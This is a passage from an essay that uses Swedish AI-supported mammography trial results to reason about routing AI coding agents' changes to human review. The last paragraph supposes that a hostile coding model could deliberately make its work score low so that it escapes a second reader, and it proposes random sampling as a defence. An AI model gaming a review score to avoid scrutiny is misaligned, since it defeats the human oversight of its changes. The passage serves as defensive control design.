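The 7% of examinations that got a second reader contained 85% of the cancers found. A Claude Code user is in nearly the opposite position to these readers, because almost every prompt the user sees is harmless. Lång and colleagues expected the scores to make radiologists more alert when the risk was high and less inclined to raise false alarms when it was low.

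In the full trial, screening with AI detected more cancers with much less work for radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), by Hernström and colleagues, reports 338 cancers detected at screening in the AI group and 262 in the control group. Radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, a reduction of 44.2%. At 50 examinations an hour, the pace Lång and colleagues assume, that saves about 970 hours.

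Finding more cancers is not enough to show that the procedure misses fewer, since some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, therefore counted interval cancers, which are the ones that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due:

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
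|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Using the same measures as for the billing company, the miss rate fell from 26.2% to 19.5% and the false alarm rate stayed at 1.5%. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, because the 95% range for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.65 to 1.18. The result still met the trial's target of ruling out an increase of more than 20%.

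Routing alone can't explain the improvement. Removing the second reader from most examinations should, if anything, lower detection, so the scores and marks must have helped the remaining readers enough to more than offset the lost readings. The trial introduced the routing, scores and marks together, so it can't separate their effects. It also used one AI system at one centre, with mostly experienced radiologists. Other trials point the same way, however. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* cites one in which an AI and one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and the AI alone found 2% fewer.

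Unlike a tumour, a hostile coding model might deliberately produce work that scores low. If only high-scoring changes went to a second reader, that work would get the least review. The billing company could copy the Swedish procedure to catch ordinary mistakes, but it would also need to send a second reader a random sample of low-scoring changes and every change that touches customer records, whatever its score.
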